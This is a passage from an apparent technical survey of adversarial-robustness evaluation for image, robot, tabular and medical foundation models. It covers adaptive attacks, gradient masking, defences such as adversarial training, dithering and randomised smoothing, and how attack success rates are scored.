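Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, compared the two on image models from the DINO family. Both attacks had the same budget of 8/255 and the same 20 steps. The most revealing results come from a backbone hardened with a method called DeACL, which trains it to give altered images nearly the same embeddings as the originals:

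| Task | Measure | No attack | Attack on the embedding | Attack through the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| Classifying STL10 images | Accuracy | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Outlining objects (PASCAL VOC) | Overlap with true outline | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Estimating depth (NYU-Depth) | Error, lower is better | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

An evaluator who attacked only the embedding would have called this backbone robust. The embedding attack maximizes how far the embedding moves, but only moves in certain directions affect the final layer's output. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (0.5, 3), and the final layer picks class A whenever the first number is positive. Moving the embedding a distance of 6, to (0.5, 9), leaves the answer unchanged, while moving it only 0.6, to (−0.1, 3), changes the answer to class B. DeACL had reduced the long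 moves without preventing the short ones that change the class.

The embedding attack works much better on backbones without a defence. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues used it on a small DINOv2 model. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, and the overlap score for outlining objects fell from 81.4% to 11.6%. By contrast, an attack aimed at outlining left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The embedding attack is therefore a good first test. A backbone that fails it is clearly vulnerable, but passing is weak evidence of robustness, especially if the developers trained the backbone to resist that attack.

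The same attack on the same backbone gives different results on different tasks. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) attacked a backbone called SwAV by adding the same perturbation to every image. The attack's success rate ranged from 45.25% to 92.11% across four datasets.

The robustness ranking of backbones on ImageNet can also change on new tasks after fine-tuning. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy) tested eight pretrained image models on ImageNet, then adapted them to other datasets by either training only a new final layer or fine-tuning all the weights. It compared how much accuracy each model lost on ImageNet and on the new tasks using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For attacks tailored to each image, the correlation was 0.79 with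 only a new final layer and 0.12 after full fine-tuning. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the drop is large.

For universal perturbations, where one change must work on every image, the correlation stayed high after fine-tuning, at 0.88. A backbone ranking may therefore help in assessing the risk from a printed sticker but be nearly useless for attacks tailored to each input. The study also found no strong link between robustness on ImageNet and robustness when outlining objects.

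On CIFAR-10, the models' robustness ranking changed with how they were adapted to the task. With only a new final layer, SwAV lost 79% of its accuracy under attack, the most of the eight models. After full fine-tuning it lost 17%, the least. A model pretrained on labelled images lost the least with only a new final layer (53%) and the most after full fine-tuning (35%). These figures come from a weak one-step attack, so some of the apparent gains from fine-tuning might vanish under a stronger one.

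### How long and how to fine-tune

The amount of fine-tuning matters as well. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted one pretrained image model using seven methods and six datasets, producing 231 fine-tuned models. They attacked the models on five of the datasets and used the sixth to test them on unaltered images in unfamiliar styles. They attacked each model repeatedly during fine-tuning, every 50 steps at first, using PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

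Robust accuracy rose early and then declined. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, it peaked at about 25% near step 400 and ended at about 10%. Clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps with four of the methods. Two teams that fine-tuned the same backbone on the same data could therefore report robust accuracies of 25% and 10% because they stopped at different times.

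Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that the model first uses robust patterns from pretraining and later learns non-robust ones that raise clean accuracy. But part of the early rise in robust accuracy is automatic, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and a model with an untrained final layer classifies few images correctly. The later decline is more informative, because clean accuracy was still rising or steady at the time.

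The best fine-tuning method depended on the dataset. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Compacter, which adds small trainable modules inside the network, came first on Caltech-256 with 0.34 but fifth of seven on CIFAR-10 with 0.09. BitFit, which adjusts only the constants added at each layer, came first on CIFAR-10 with 0.21. The study used one architecture and one attack with a small budget, so the ranking might differ for other architectures or attacks. In MedFM-Robust, too, most of the gap between LoRA and full retraining came from a single model.

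Fine-tuning can reduce or increase robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compared ten fine-tuned text models with the models they were fine-tuned from. The eight based on BERT were less robust than their originals, while the two based on another architecture, Electra, were more robust.

Fine-tuning can make a model less robust without lowering its score on the standard test. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned the robot model π0.5 further on individual LIBERO tasks. On one task, it still succeeded every time from the standard starting positions. But when they moved the target object by a few centimetres, with no attacker involved, it succeeded only 34.7% of the time, down from 93.3% before the extra fine-tuning.

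### Model size and the attacker's access

Larger models sometimes withstand an attack better, but it can be hard to tell why. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked DINOv2 models on an image search task, the smallest model's score fell from 82.1 to 0.6 and the largest model's from 85.2 to 7.4. They attribute the difference to the larger model's longer embeddings, which have 1,536 numbers instead of 384. But the attack used 50 steps on every model, and the largest might need more steps. Rerunning the attack with 100 steps would help separate the two explanations.

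Models with different architectures also tend to differ in size. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, a vision transformer trained with MoCoV3 lost 61% of its ImageNet accuracy under attack, and one about four times as large lost 51%. A ResNet, which is an older design, lost 46% with the same training method, although it was about the same size as the smaller transformer. With DINO, however, the large transformer lost less than the ResNet (42% compared with 55%).

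The attacker's access can affect scores even more. Pulfer and colleagues used the public weights of DINOv2 to make adversarial images, then tested them on versions of the model that had been trained further. Accuracy was 0.2% for the original backbone with a new final layer, 10.4% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had changed the weights so much that the attack mostly failed.

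The 92.4% measures how well the fine-tuned model resists an attacker who has only the public weights, not one who also has the fine-tuned weights. If a benchmark attacks open models directly but tests closed models only with adversarial examples made for open ones, the closed models will tend to look more robust for this reason alone. The table should state the attacker's access for every model and not rank the two groups together.

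### Controls for a fair comparison

To compare backbones, an evaluator should fine-tune each on the same data, with the same method and stopping rule. The exact settings can differ, because a learning rate that suits one model may work poorly for another. A fair approach is to try the same number of settings for each model and choose among them by the same measure. Robustness can fall while clean accuracy rises, so the evaluator also has to decide in advance which of the two to use as that measure.

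Robustness scores are easier to interpret when the models have the same clean accuracy, and evaluators can match it by stopping each model's training at the same level. Often no such level exists, because one model is more accurate throughout training. Evaluators should then report clean and attacked performance side by side. AttackVLA's patch results would be much clearer with a column for clean performance.

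Evaluators have to port attacks to each architecture and check that the ported versions work. For an action tokeniser, they can first encode the target movement, decode it and confirm that the robot would do what the attacker wants. They can then run the unlimited-budget check by letting a patch cover the whole image or a text attack rewrite the whole instruction. AttackVLA's high success rates on OpenVLA show that most of its attacks work on that model, but not that they work on the other models.

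Default settings can also change a ranking. LIBERO-Plus, a more varied version of LIBERO, adds technical parameters to most of its written instructions. On one suite, Ide and colleagues found that π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points with these parameters and trailed by 12.4 points without them.

Robot models also differ in how many movements they carry out before looking at the scene again. Among the models Ide and colleagues tested, the default ranged from 7 to 50. At LIBERO's rate of 20 movements per second, a robot that carries out 50 movements at a time looks once every 2.5 seconds, which gives a patch fewer chances to mislead it. Ide and colleagues recommend reporting this number and the exact text each model received.

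An attack that can't run on a model should be marked "not applicable" and left out of averages. Entering 0% would make the model look robust to an attack nobody tested on it. With zeros for UADA and UPA, π0-fast's average attack success rate would fall from 21.75% to 14.5%. Comparing averages can still mislead if they cover different attacks. Suppose attack 1 succeeds 80% of the time on model A but can't run on model B, while attack 2 succeeds 20% of the time on A and 30% on B. B has a lower average success rate (30%, compared with 50% for A), but is more vulnerable to the only attack that both models faced.

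In AttackVLA, four attacks ran on all three models, averaging 72.9% on OpenVLA, 38.7% on SpatialVLA and 21.75% on π0-fast, the same order as in the full table. But these averages don't show how the strongest attack performed, and FreezeVLA's rates of 73.32% on SpatialVLA and 59.80% on π0-fast are much closer together.

### Comparing models as released

Many users would object that these controls are irrelevant to their choice of model. A warehouse manager choosing between OpenVLA and π0-fast gets each model with its own tokeniser, training data and default settings. A tokeniser that happens to stop an attack still makes the robot safer. Models retrained under identical conditions would differ from the ones available to the manager.

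This is a good reason to compare released models, but not to use attacks that don't fit them. The manager can still learn from AttackVLA that several published attacks rarely work on π0-fast without modification. That protects the robot from people who only download other people's code, but the protection may end as soon as someone adapts an attack to FAST, which is a published method.

The right design depends on the question:

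| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Which model should a user deploy? | Released models with their default settings, using attacks ported to each one |
| Does the tokeniser affect robustness? | One model trained with each tokeniser on the same data |
| Which backbone should a developer start from? | Several backbones with the same fine-tuning data and method, attacked through each task |
| Which fine-tuning method preserves robustness best? | One backbone with several methods, tested throughout training |
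| Can outsiders use public weights to attack a private model? | Attacks made on the public model and tried on the fine-tuned one |

AttackVLA uses the first design without porting the attacks, but its explanation for the ranking answers the second question. Its data can't support that explanation because no two of its models differ only in their tokeniser.

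## Testing defences against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence is anything developers add to a model to make it harder to attack, such as extra training, a filter that cleans the inputs or a second model that rejects suspicious ones. Evaluators measure its value by attacking the model with and without it. This comparison can mislead because an attack built for one system may fail on another that is no more robust, which is also why RoboGCG's 0% on π0-fast can mislead. Evaluators therefore need adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how it works.

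### The main kinds of defence

Adversarial training changes the model's weights. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each input:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

For each small batch of data, the developer uses an attack such as PGD to search for the change δ that raises the loss most (the "max"). The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs, keeping their original labels (the "min"). The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed. If the attack takes ten steps, each adjustment requires eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. The search is approximate, so a model trained with a weak attack may learn to resist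 only weak attacks. When Croce and colleagues described RobustBench in 2021, the best entries still used variants of this method, and every highly robust model had noticeably lower clean accuracy than an ordinary one.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) developed a form of adversarial training for language models that needs less computation and perturbs the word embeddings during fine-tuning. One backward pass can compute gradients for both the embeddings and the weights. FreeLB uses the embedding gradients to improve the perturbation and saves the weight gradients from each pass, then uses all the saved gradients in a single weight update. With three inner steps, it needs three passes per update, where ordinary adversarial training would need four. That is still about three times the computation of normal fine-tuning. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes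 an entry in a language-processing contest, reports dropping FreeLB from the larger model because of this extra computation.

FreeLB raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. These scores come from ordinary test data, so they are not evidence of robustness. On a DNA model, FreeLB would train on embeddings that match no real sequence, as in SafeGenes, so an evaluator would have to test the trained model with real substitutions.

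Detectors leave the model unchanged and reject inputs that look altered. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that gets past many of them. The attacker picks an ordinary input from another class, then alters the input under attack until its activations at one of the network's inner layers match those of the ordinary input. A detector that relies on those activations then has little basis for telling the two inputs apart.

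Input transformations blur, compress or round an input before the model receives it. They are popular for foundation models because developers can add them without retraining the model.

Certified methods aim for a proof. In randomised smoothing, the model answers many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. If that answer has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter the winner:

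$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model gives the same answer on 100 noisy copies. Then, with 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 0.933, so p_B is at most 0.067 and R is 0.75. If the model gives the same answer on 1,000 copies, R rises to 1.23. The share of test inputs with a correct answer and an R above the budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy, apart from the small chance of a sampling error.

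The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, which has to process many noisy copies of every input. It also doesn't carry over directly to DNA, because bases are discrete and can't be changed by fractional amounts.

### Stored examples and new ones

The least demanding way to test a defence is to make adversarial examples against the undefended model, store them and run them on the defended one, as DEEPSEC did. This can miss attacks that would work on the defended model. Suppose a model takes a single number as input and labels anything below 5 as class A, and an attacker may move an input by up to 2. The attack moves an input of 4 to 5.1, which changes the label. If a developer then shifts the boundary to 5.5, the stored example no longer works, but the attacker can move the original input to 5.6, which is still within the limit.

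Suppose an attack defeats a model on all of 1,000 test inputs. A developer adds a defence that leaves clean accuracy unchanged, and 800 of the 1,000 adversarial examples stored from that attack stop working, so the defence seems to block 80% of attacks. The evaluator then reruns the attack to generate new examples against the defended model and defeats it on 700 inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 30%. Only the 30% figure can support a claim about robustness, because a real attacker would also target the model in use.

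The stored examples are still worth keeping because they may succeed on inputs where the new attack failed. If 50 of the 200 that still work are for such inputs, the upper bound on robust accuracy falls from 30% to 25%. RobustBench's best known robust accuracy for Stable Neural ODE came from examples made against an older model.

Djilani and colleagues tested TabPFNv2, a tabular foundation model, on altered phishing links with no defence in place. It caught 90.0% of the links altered to fool a different model, VIME, but only 25.4% of those altered to fool TabPFNv2 itself. An evaluator who had only the VIME examples could have added a defence that did nothing and reported 90% robustness.

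### When gradients mislead the attacker

Rerunning the attack is not enough if the defence deprives it of useful gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three ways a defence can cause this problem, known as gradient masking. The defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient changes from run to run. Or it may process the input so many times that the gradient becomes extremely small or large.

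Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10. Moving a pixel from 101 to 102 leaves the rounded value at 100, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot make progress. But the rounded value is always close to the original. The attacker can run the real rounding step on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, pretend that it returned its input unchanged. If g is the rounding step and f the model, the approximation is

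$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker can use any smooth function that resembles the troublesome step in the backward pass, but must keep the real step in the forward pass. When Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner, who devised the method, used the approximation in both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence and many times weaker against another. BPDA often needs extra iterations because each gradient is slightly wrong.

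An evaluator could try BPDA on Chronos, a forecasting model that sorts its inputs into bins. The forward pass would use the real bins, and the backward pass would use a smooth path between the embeddings of neighbouring bins.

The standard remedy for randomness is to average the gradient over several runs, a method known as expectation over transformation, or EOT:

$$\text{average gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f_{r_1}(x) + \dots + \nabla_x f_{r_n}(x)}{n}$$

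Each r_i is a fresh draw of the defence's randomness, and n is the number of runs. If the gradient for one pixel is +3, −2, +2 and +1 on four runs, the average is +1, and the attacker should raise the pixel's value. An attacker who used only the second run would lower it. Averaging makes each step take n times as much computation.

Some defences clean an input over many rounds. An attacker can sometimes search only among inputs that this cleaning would leave unchanged, and so leave the cleaning step out of the attack.

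### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 5% or less for five of the seven, and to 9% and 55% for the other two. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The better known kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 0.031.

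According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 defences they examined from three leading conferences, without needing new techniques. In many cases, the inventors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without considering how to adapt the attack to their own.

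One of the 13 was k-Winners-Take-All, the model that prompted RobustBench's automatic warning. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input can change which outputs it keeps. It was designed this way to mask gradients.

Another common fault was a loss that could be highest for an attack that fails. Suppose an attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector, and adds together a score for each, where a positive score means the attack fooled that part. An input that scores 10 on the classifier and −1 on the detector totals 9, but the detector catches it. An input that scores 2 and 1 fools both but totals only 3, so even a perfect search for the highest total would pick the wrong input. Maximising the smaller of the two scores solves the problem, since the first input then scores −1 and the second 1.

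Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences that extended adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the examples the model needed to learn from.

Re-evaluations have continued to overturn results. In 2024, Carlini reduced one defence's robust accuracy to 0% by changing one line of code. Re-evaluations can also be wrong. For example, the attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles exceeded its own budget. Several defences published since 2025 for specialised models have the weaknesses that Tramèr and colleagues described.

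### RobustBench's entry rules

RobustBench avoids much of this trouble by refusing defences that its standard attack cannot test reliably. It has three rules:

| A model must have | Reason for the rule | Specialised systems it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients that are generally not zero | Gradient attacks fail, and black-box attacks are usually weaker | Models that round or bin their inputs, such as Chronos |
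| The same output every time for the same input | Gradients become noisy, and averaging them is not always enough | Flow-matching robot models and randomised smoothing |
| No optimisation loop when it makes a prediction | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive | Defences that solve a new optimisation problem to clean each input |

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules and have no proof of robustness often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. BPDA and EOT can help, but evaluators have to adapt them to each defence, which defeats the purpose of a standard test. AutoAttack warns users when a model breaks a rule.

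Random outputs also make robust accuracy harder to define. Suppose a model gives the right answer to an altered image on 70% of runs. Its robust accuracy on that image is 70% if the attacker has one attempt, but 0.7⁵, or 17%, if the attacker can submit the image five times and needs only one error. A benchmark that includes models with random outputs therefore needs a stated limit on the number of attempts.

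The rules concern how easy a model is to test, and a model that breaks them may still be robust. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and makes some certificates possible. They plan to relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test.

### Hardening the context of a tabular model

A developer can harden TabPFNv2 and TabICL by changing the labelled rows in the context instead of the weights. Djilani and colleagues call this adversarial in-context learning (AICL). They split the context into five parts and attack each part in turn, using the other four as context. They then replace the original rows with the altered ones but keep the correct labels. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds, always starting from the clean rows so that the changes don't build up.

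They made one hardened context with CAA, the two-stage attack from TabularBench, and another with CAPGD, which is only the first, gradient-based stage. The table shows the share of phishing links that each model still caught under new attacks:

| Context | TabPFNv2 under CAPGD | TabPFNv2 under CAA | TabICL under CAPGD | TabICL under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 25.2% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
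| Hardened with CAPGD | 94.7% | 25.9% | 95.8% | 31.0% |
| Hardened with CAA | 96.1% | 69.4% | 97.0% | 75.6% |

The CAPGD context made hardly any difference to TabPFNv2's robustness under CAA, although an evaluator who tested only with CAPGD would conclude that it had almost solved the problem. It was more useful on the intensive-care data, where it raised TabPFNv2's score under CAA from 30.8% to 42.5%.

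Djilani and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training of the weights, which worked less well. Training against CAPGD reduced TabICL's score under CAA on the credit data from 10.2% to 4.3%. This fits the warning from Tramèr and colleagues about training with weak attacks.

The attacker in these tests knew the defence and had access to both the weights and the hardened context. AICL adds no step at prediction time, so an ordinary white-box attack already covers the whole defence. The attacker's budget was 0.5, larger than the 0.3 used for hardening. The length of the search is less convincing. CAA ran for 100 rounds, and on the undefended models, going from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the score on the phishing data. The scores of 69.4% and 75.6% would probably fall with a longer search.

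Hardening with CAA needed no new data and lowered overall clean accuracy on the phishing data by only about one point, from 96.4% to 95.3% for TabPFNv2 and to 95.7% for TabICL. Preparing TabPFNv2's context with CAPGD took about two hours on the phishing data and nearly six on the intensive-care data.

### SafeMed-R1 and the attack used in training

Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, applied adversarial training to a model that answers questions about medical images. They used almost 89,000 pairs of images and questions, covering eight kinds of imaging. The model first learns from correct answers and then from a reward for well-reasoned ones, and in both stages PGD supplies altered inputs. One version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other answers directly:

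| Version | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Ordinary | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Direct answers | Adversarial | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Written reasoning | Ordinary | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Written reasoning | Adversarial | 91.47% | 84.45% |

The gain of almost 60 points was measured only against the kind of attack that the model trained on. The CAPGD context for TabPFNv2 also looked excellent against its own training attack. Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try other attack families, attacks on the text or adaptive attacks on the reasoning. The attacker can use the defended model's gradients but doesn't otherwise exploit knowledge of the defence.

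The test attack may also be weak. Before any medical fine-tuning, the same model had no defence, yet its accuracy fell only from 78.00% to 59.50% under PGD. Even the ordinary fine-tuned models kept about 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. A strong attack that targets a wrong answer for each image should push accuracy below that. In another study, PGD with a much smaller budget than RobustBench's reduced the accuracy of an undefended DINOv2 image classifier to 0.00%.

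Pramana and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes the model more robust, because the version with written reasoning did 2.2 points better under attack after adversarial training. After ordinary training, however, it did worse than the version without. A long chain of reasoning may also make it harder for PGD to find a change that affects the final answer, so the result could reflect a weaker attack.

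The paper describes randomised smoothing as part of the defence and states the theorem behind it, but reports no certified accuracy, noting that smoothing takes a lot of computation for large models. The 84.45% is therefore an upper bound with no lower bound. Adversarial training used the same questions and images as ordinary training, but took 192 hours rather than 144 for each kind of imaging on 16 high-end GPUs and reduced clean accuracy by nearly three points.

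### Dithering and a partly informed attacker

The other study, *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), tested an input transformation on general-purpose image models. Dithering is an old printing technique that reduces an image to a few colour levels. With three levels, every colour value becomes 0, 127.5 or 255. A value of 100 becomes 127.5, and the method subtracts the extra 27.5 from neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed, which keeps the average colour about right. A blur then smooths out the resulting speckles.

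SIA, the strongest attack in the study, optimises its changes to an image over randomly resized, flipped and rotated copies so that the changes survive processing. It reduced the undefended DINOv2 model's classification accuracy to 0.39%. With three-level dithering and blur as the defence, accuracy under the same attack was 79.55%. But the attacker didn't know about the defence, so this figure measures accuracy on stored examples made against the undefended model.

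Belousov and colleagues then tested an informed attacker, who rounds the image to a few levels during the search and uses BPDA to get past the rounding. They tried ten settings and reported the most damaging one, which left 77.33%. They conclude that the defence holds up even in the worst case, but their results suggest that the informed attack did not work properly:

- Rounding at every step almost disabled the attack. Even the undefended model's accuracy rose from 0.39% to 91.61%.
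- Rounding half the time to three levels, the defence's own setting, left 81.00%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse than one who knows nothing, because the extra knowledge can simply be ignored.
- As they describe it, the attack imitates the rounding but not the spreading of errors to neighbouring pixels, and it leaves out the blur. The blur has ordinary gradients, so including it would be easy.

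A better attack would run the complete defence on every forward pass and use the approximation only for the dithering step. Until someone tries this, the 77.33% is a loose upper bound. In the study's most striking result, a larger model scored 88.85 on image search under attack, compared with 88.91 on clean images without the defence, but the attacker in that test did not know about the defence.

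The defence needs no training or extra data. It reduced clean classification accuracy from 94.89% to 90.83%, and the overlap score for outlining objects from 79.26% to 72.12%. Blur alone had the same clean classification accuracy and kept 69.72% accuracy under the uninformed attack, so dithering accounts for only about ten points of the apparent gain.

### A robot defence and an attack it did not train on

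Xu and colleagues defended OpenVLA against patches by retraining its visual encoder, the part that turns a camera image into embeddings. They made new patches throughout training with their own attack, EDPA, which disturbs these embeddings. The retrained encoder E should give the same embeddings as the original encoder E₀ gives for the clean image v, whether or not the image contains a patch δ:

$$\min_{E}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

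Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the robot's failure rates were:

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100.0% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

The retrained encoder almost eliminates the harm from random patches, which is useful in itself because a robot may encounter stickers and labels that nobody designed to fool it. It is much less effective against deliberate attacks. UADA replaces EDPA as the strongest attack once the encoder is retrained, and it still makes the robot fail 97.4% of the time on LIBERO-10, the hardest suite.

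UADA may do better because it follows gradients through the whole model to the robot's movements, while the defence only keeps the embeddings steady. DeACL, the image defence with the same aim, was also much weaker against attacks that targeted the task.

Xu and colleagues do not specify in their main results whether they made new test patches against the retrained encoder, so it is unclear how much the attacker knew. If they reused patches made against the original encoder, new ones could raise the failure rates further. The defence reuses existing robot recordings and leaves the language model unchanged, so it takes fewer resources than retraining the whole system. The average clean failure rate rose by only 1.5 points, but this includes a rise of 5.3 points on one suite and a fall of 4.1 on another.

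### Making adaptive tests comparable

Adaptive attacks are hard to fit into a benchmark because each defence needs a different one, and attackers differ in skill and effort. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they examined.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that breaks known adaptive attacks into reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. For 10 of the 24 defended models tested, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the rest. The search is a good minimum test, but it can only combine the parts it has, so a defence that takes a new kind of attack to break could still pass.

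A benchmark can standardise the rules and leave the choice of attack open. The benchmark would first run the same automated suite of attacks on every complete defended system. Submitters would supply the defence's full code, a smooth substitute for any step without useful gradients, and their own adaptive attack. They should also explain why existing attacks might fail on the defence, a question Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to ask. Independent attackers would then try to break the defence with a fixed amount of time and computation. This step is needed because nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed their inventors' own adaptive tests.

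If the attacker has to average each gradient over 20 runs of a random defence, AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries allows only 50 PGD steps instead of 1,000. The defence could then score well just because each step takes more queries. The benchmark could limit steps instead of queries, or double the query budget until the score stops falling, and report the number of queries used separately.

As basic checks, each attack should also defeat the undefended model, succeed on every input when the budget is unlimited, and do at least as well as the stored examples. The model should never score lower against an uninformed attack than against an informed one, but in the dithering study it does at some settings. The table can then show the standard suite's result next to the lowest score from all attacks combined, much as RobustBench's does.

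Some developers would object that real attackers rarely know this much, and secrecy sometimes helps. Djilani and colleagues attacked TabPFNv2 using a copy that had only a tenth of its context rows. On the phishing data, the model caught 62.2% of the links, compared with 25.4% when the attacker had the full context. On the intensive-care data, the difference was much smaller, 36.9% against 30.8%. A benchmark can report results for both partial and full context, as long as it labels the partial-context results as protection that lasts only while the context stays secret.

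## Turning attack results into scores and rankings

An adversarial evaluation records which inputs each model got right at first and which attacks made it get them wrong. For models that write text, someone must judge whether each attack worked, which adds errors. Researchers turn these records into scores by several methods, and two of these methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### What the attack success rate divides by

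Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 100 inputs. Model A gets 90 right without an attack and model B gets 60. Under attack, both get 45 right. With a for clean accuracy and r for robust accuracy, the common scores are:

| Score | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | a | 90% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy | r | 45% | 45% |
| ASR over all inputs, counting original errors as successes | 1 − r | 55% | 55% |
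| ASR over all inputs, not counting original errors | a − r | 45% | 15% |
| ASR over initially correct inputs | (a − r)/a | 50% | 25% |

Researchers call all of the last three rows "attack success rate". *TextDecepter* (2020), which attacks text classifiers, subtracts the accuracy under attack from the original accuracy, as in the fourth row. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) divides successful attacks by all attacks, which could give the third or the last row, depending on whether the attacks include inputs the model already gets wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this.

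B does no better than A on altered inputs and far worse on ordinary ones, but it looks much more robust in the last two rows because it had fewer correct answers to lose. An extreme case is a DNA model that answers "promoter" to everything. If half the test sequences are promoters, its clean accuracy is 50%, but no attack can change its answers, so its ASR over initially correct inputs is 0%, the best possible score.

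This last score is still useful for comparing attacks on one model, because the denominator is the same for every attack. Readers who know the clean accuracy a can also convert the score to robust accuracy, r = a(1 − ASR). Without the clean accuracy, an ASR of 50% could correspond to any robust accuracy up to 50%.

Luo and colleagues define ASR as the relative drop in accuracy. This usually equals the ASR over initially correct inputs, but the two differ if an attack corrects some of the model's errors. Suppose an attack on model A breaks 50 of the 90 correct answers and corrects 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 45%, a relative drop of 50%, but the attack succeeded on 50 of the 90 initially correct inputs, or 56%. Robust accuracy is 40%, because an attacker could have left the five corrected inputs unchanged.

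Defence success rates are even less standard. Suppose a defence lowers a model's clean accuracy from 90% to 80% and raises its accuracy under attack from 30% to 60%. An evaluator could report a success rate of 50%, because the defence recovers half of the 60 points lost to the attack; 100%, because accuracy under attack doubles; or 75%, because the defended model keeps 75% of its correct answers under attack. Luo and colleagues describe their defence success rate (DSR) as the relative recovery in accuracy, which should be zero for a model with no defence. Yet they list one undefended model at 3.77%, which is exactly 100% minus its ASR of 96.23%. Reporting clean and robust accuracy with and without the defence is clearer.

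### Relative error in forecasting

Zhang and colleagues score forecasting models by the size of their errors. Their main measure, NMAE, divides the total error by the total of the actual values, so 0.10 means that forecasts are off by 10% of a typical value. They then calculate the relative error deviation, or RED:

$$\text{RED} = \frac{E_{\text{attacked}} - E_{\text{original}}}{E_{\text{original}} + c}$$

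E is the forecast error, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A RED of 2 means that the error tripled. Because the original error is in the denominator, a very accurate model can get a bad score from a small absolute change. This happened on a dataset of daily, weekly and monthly births in the United States, under a black-box attack called SimBA:

| | TimesFM | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
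| NMAE without an attack | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| RED | 3.16 | 2.50 |
| Implied NMAE under attack | about 0.08 | about 0.35 |

TimesFM has the worse RED, but its forecasts under attack are still better than those of TabPFN-TS without an attack. The implied errors are approximate, since RED is an average over 16 budgets and the published errors are rounded. The table of original errors also seems to contain a mistake. For TabPFN-TS and one other model, it lists the same value for NMAE and for a measure based on squared errors on each of the eight datasets, which could only happen if all the errors within a dataset were the same size. Even if the true NMAE of TabPFN-TS were a third lower, its error under attack would be about 0.23, still far above that of TimesFM.

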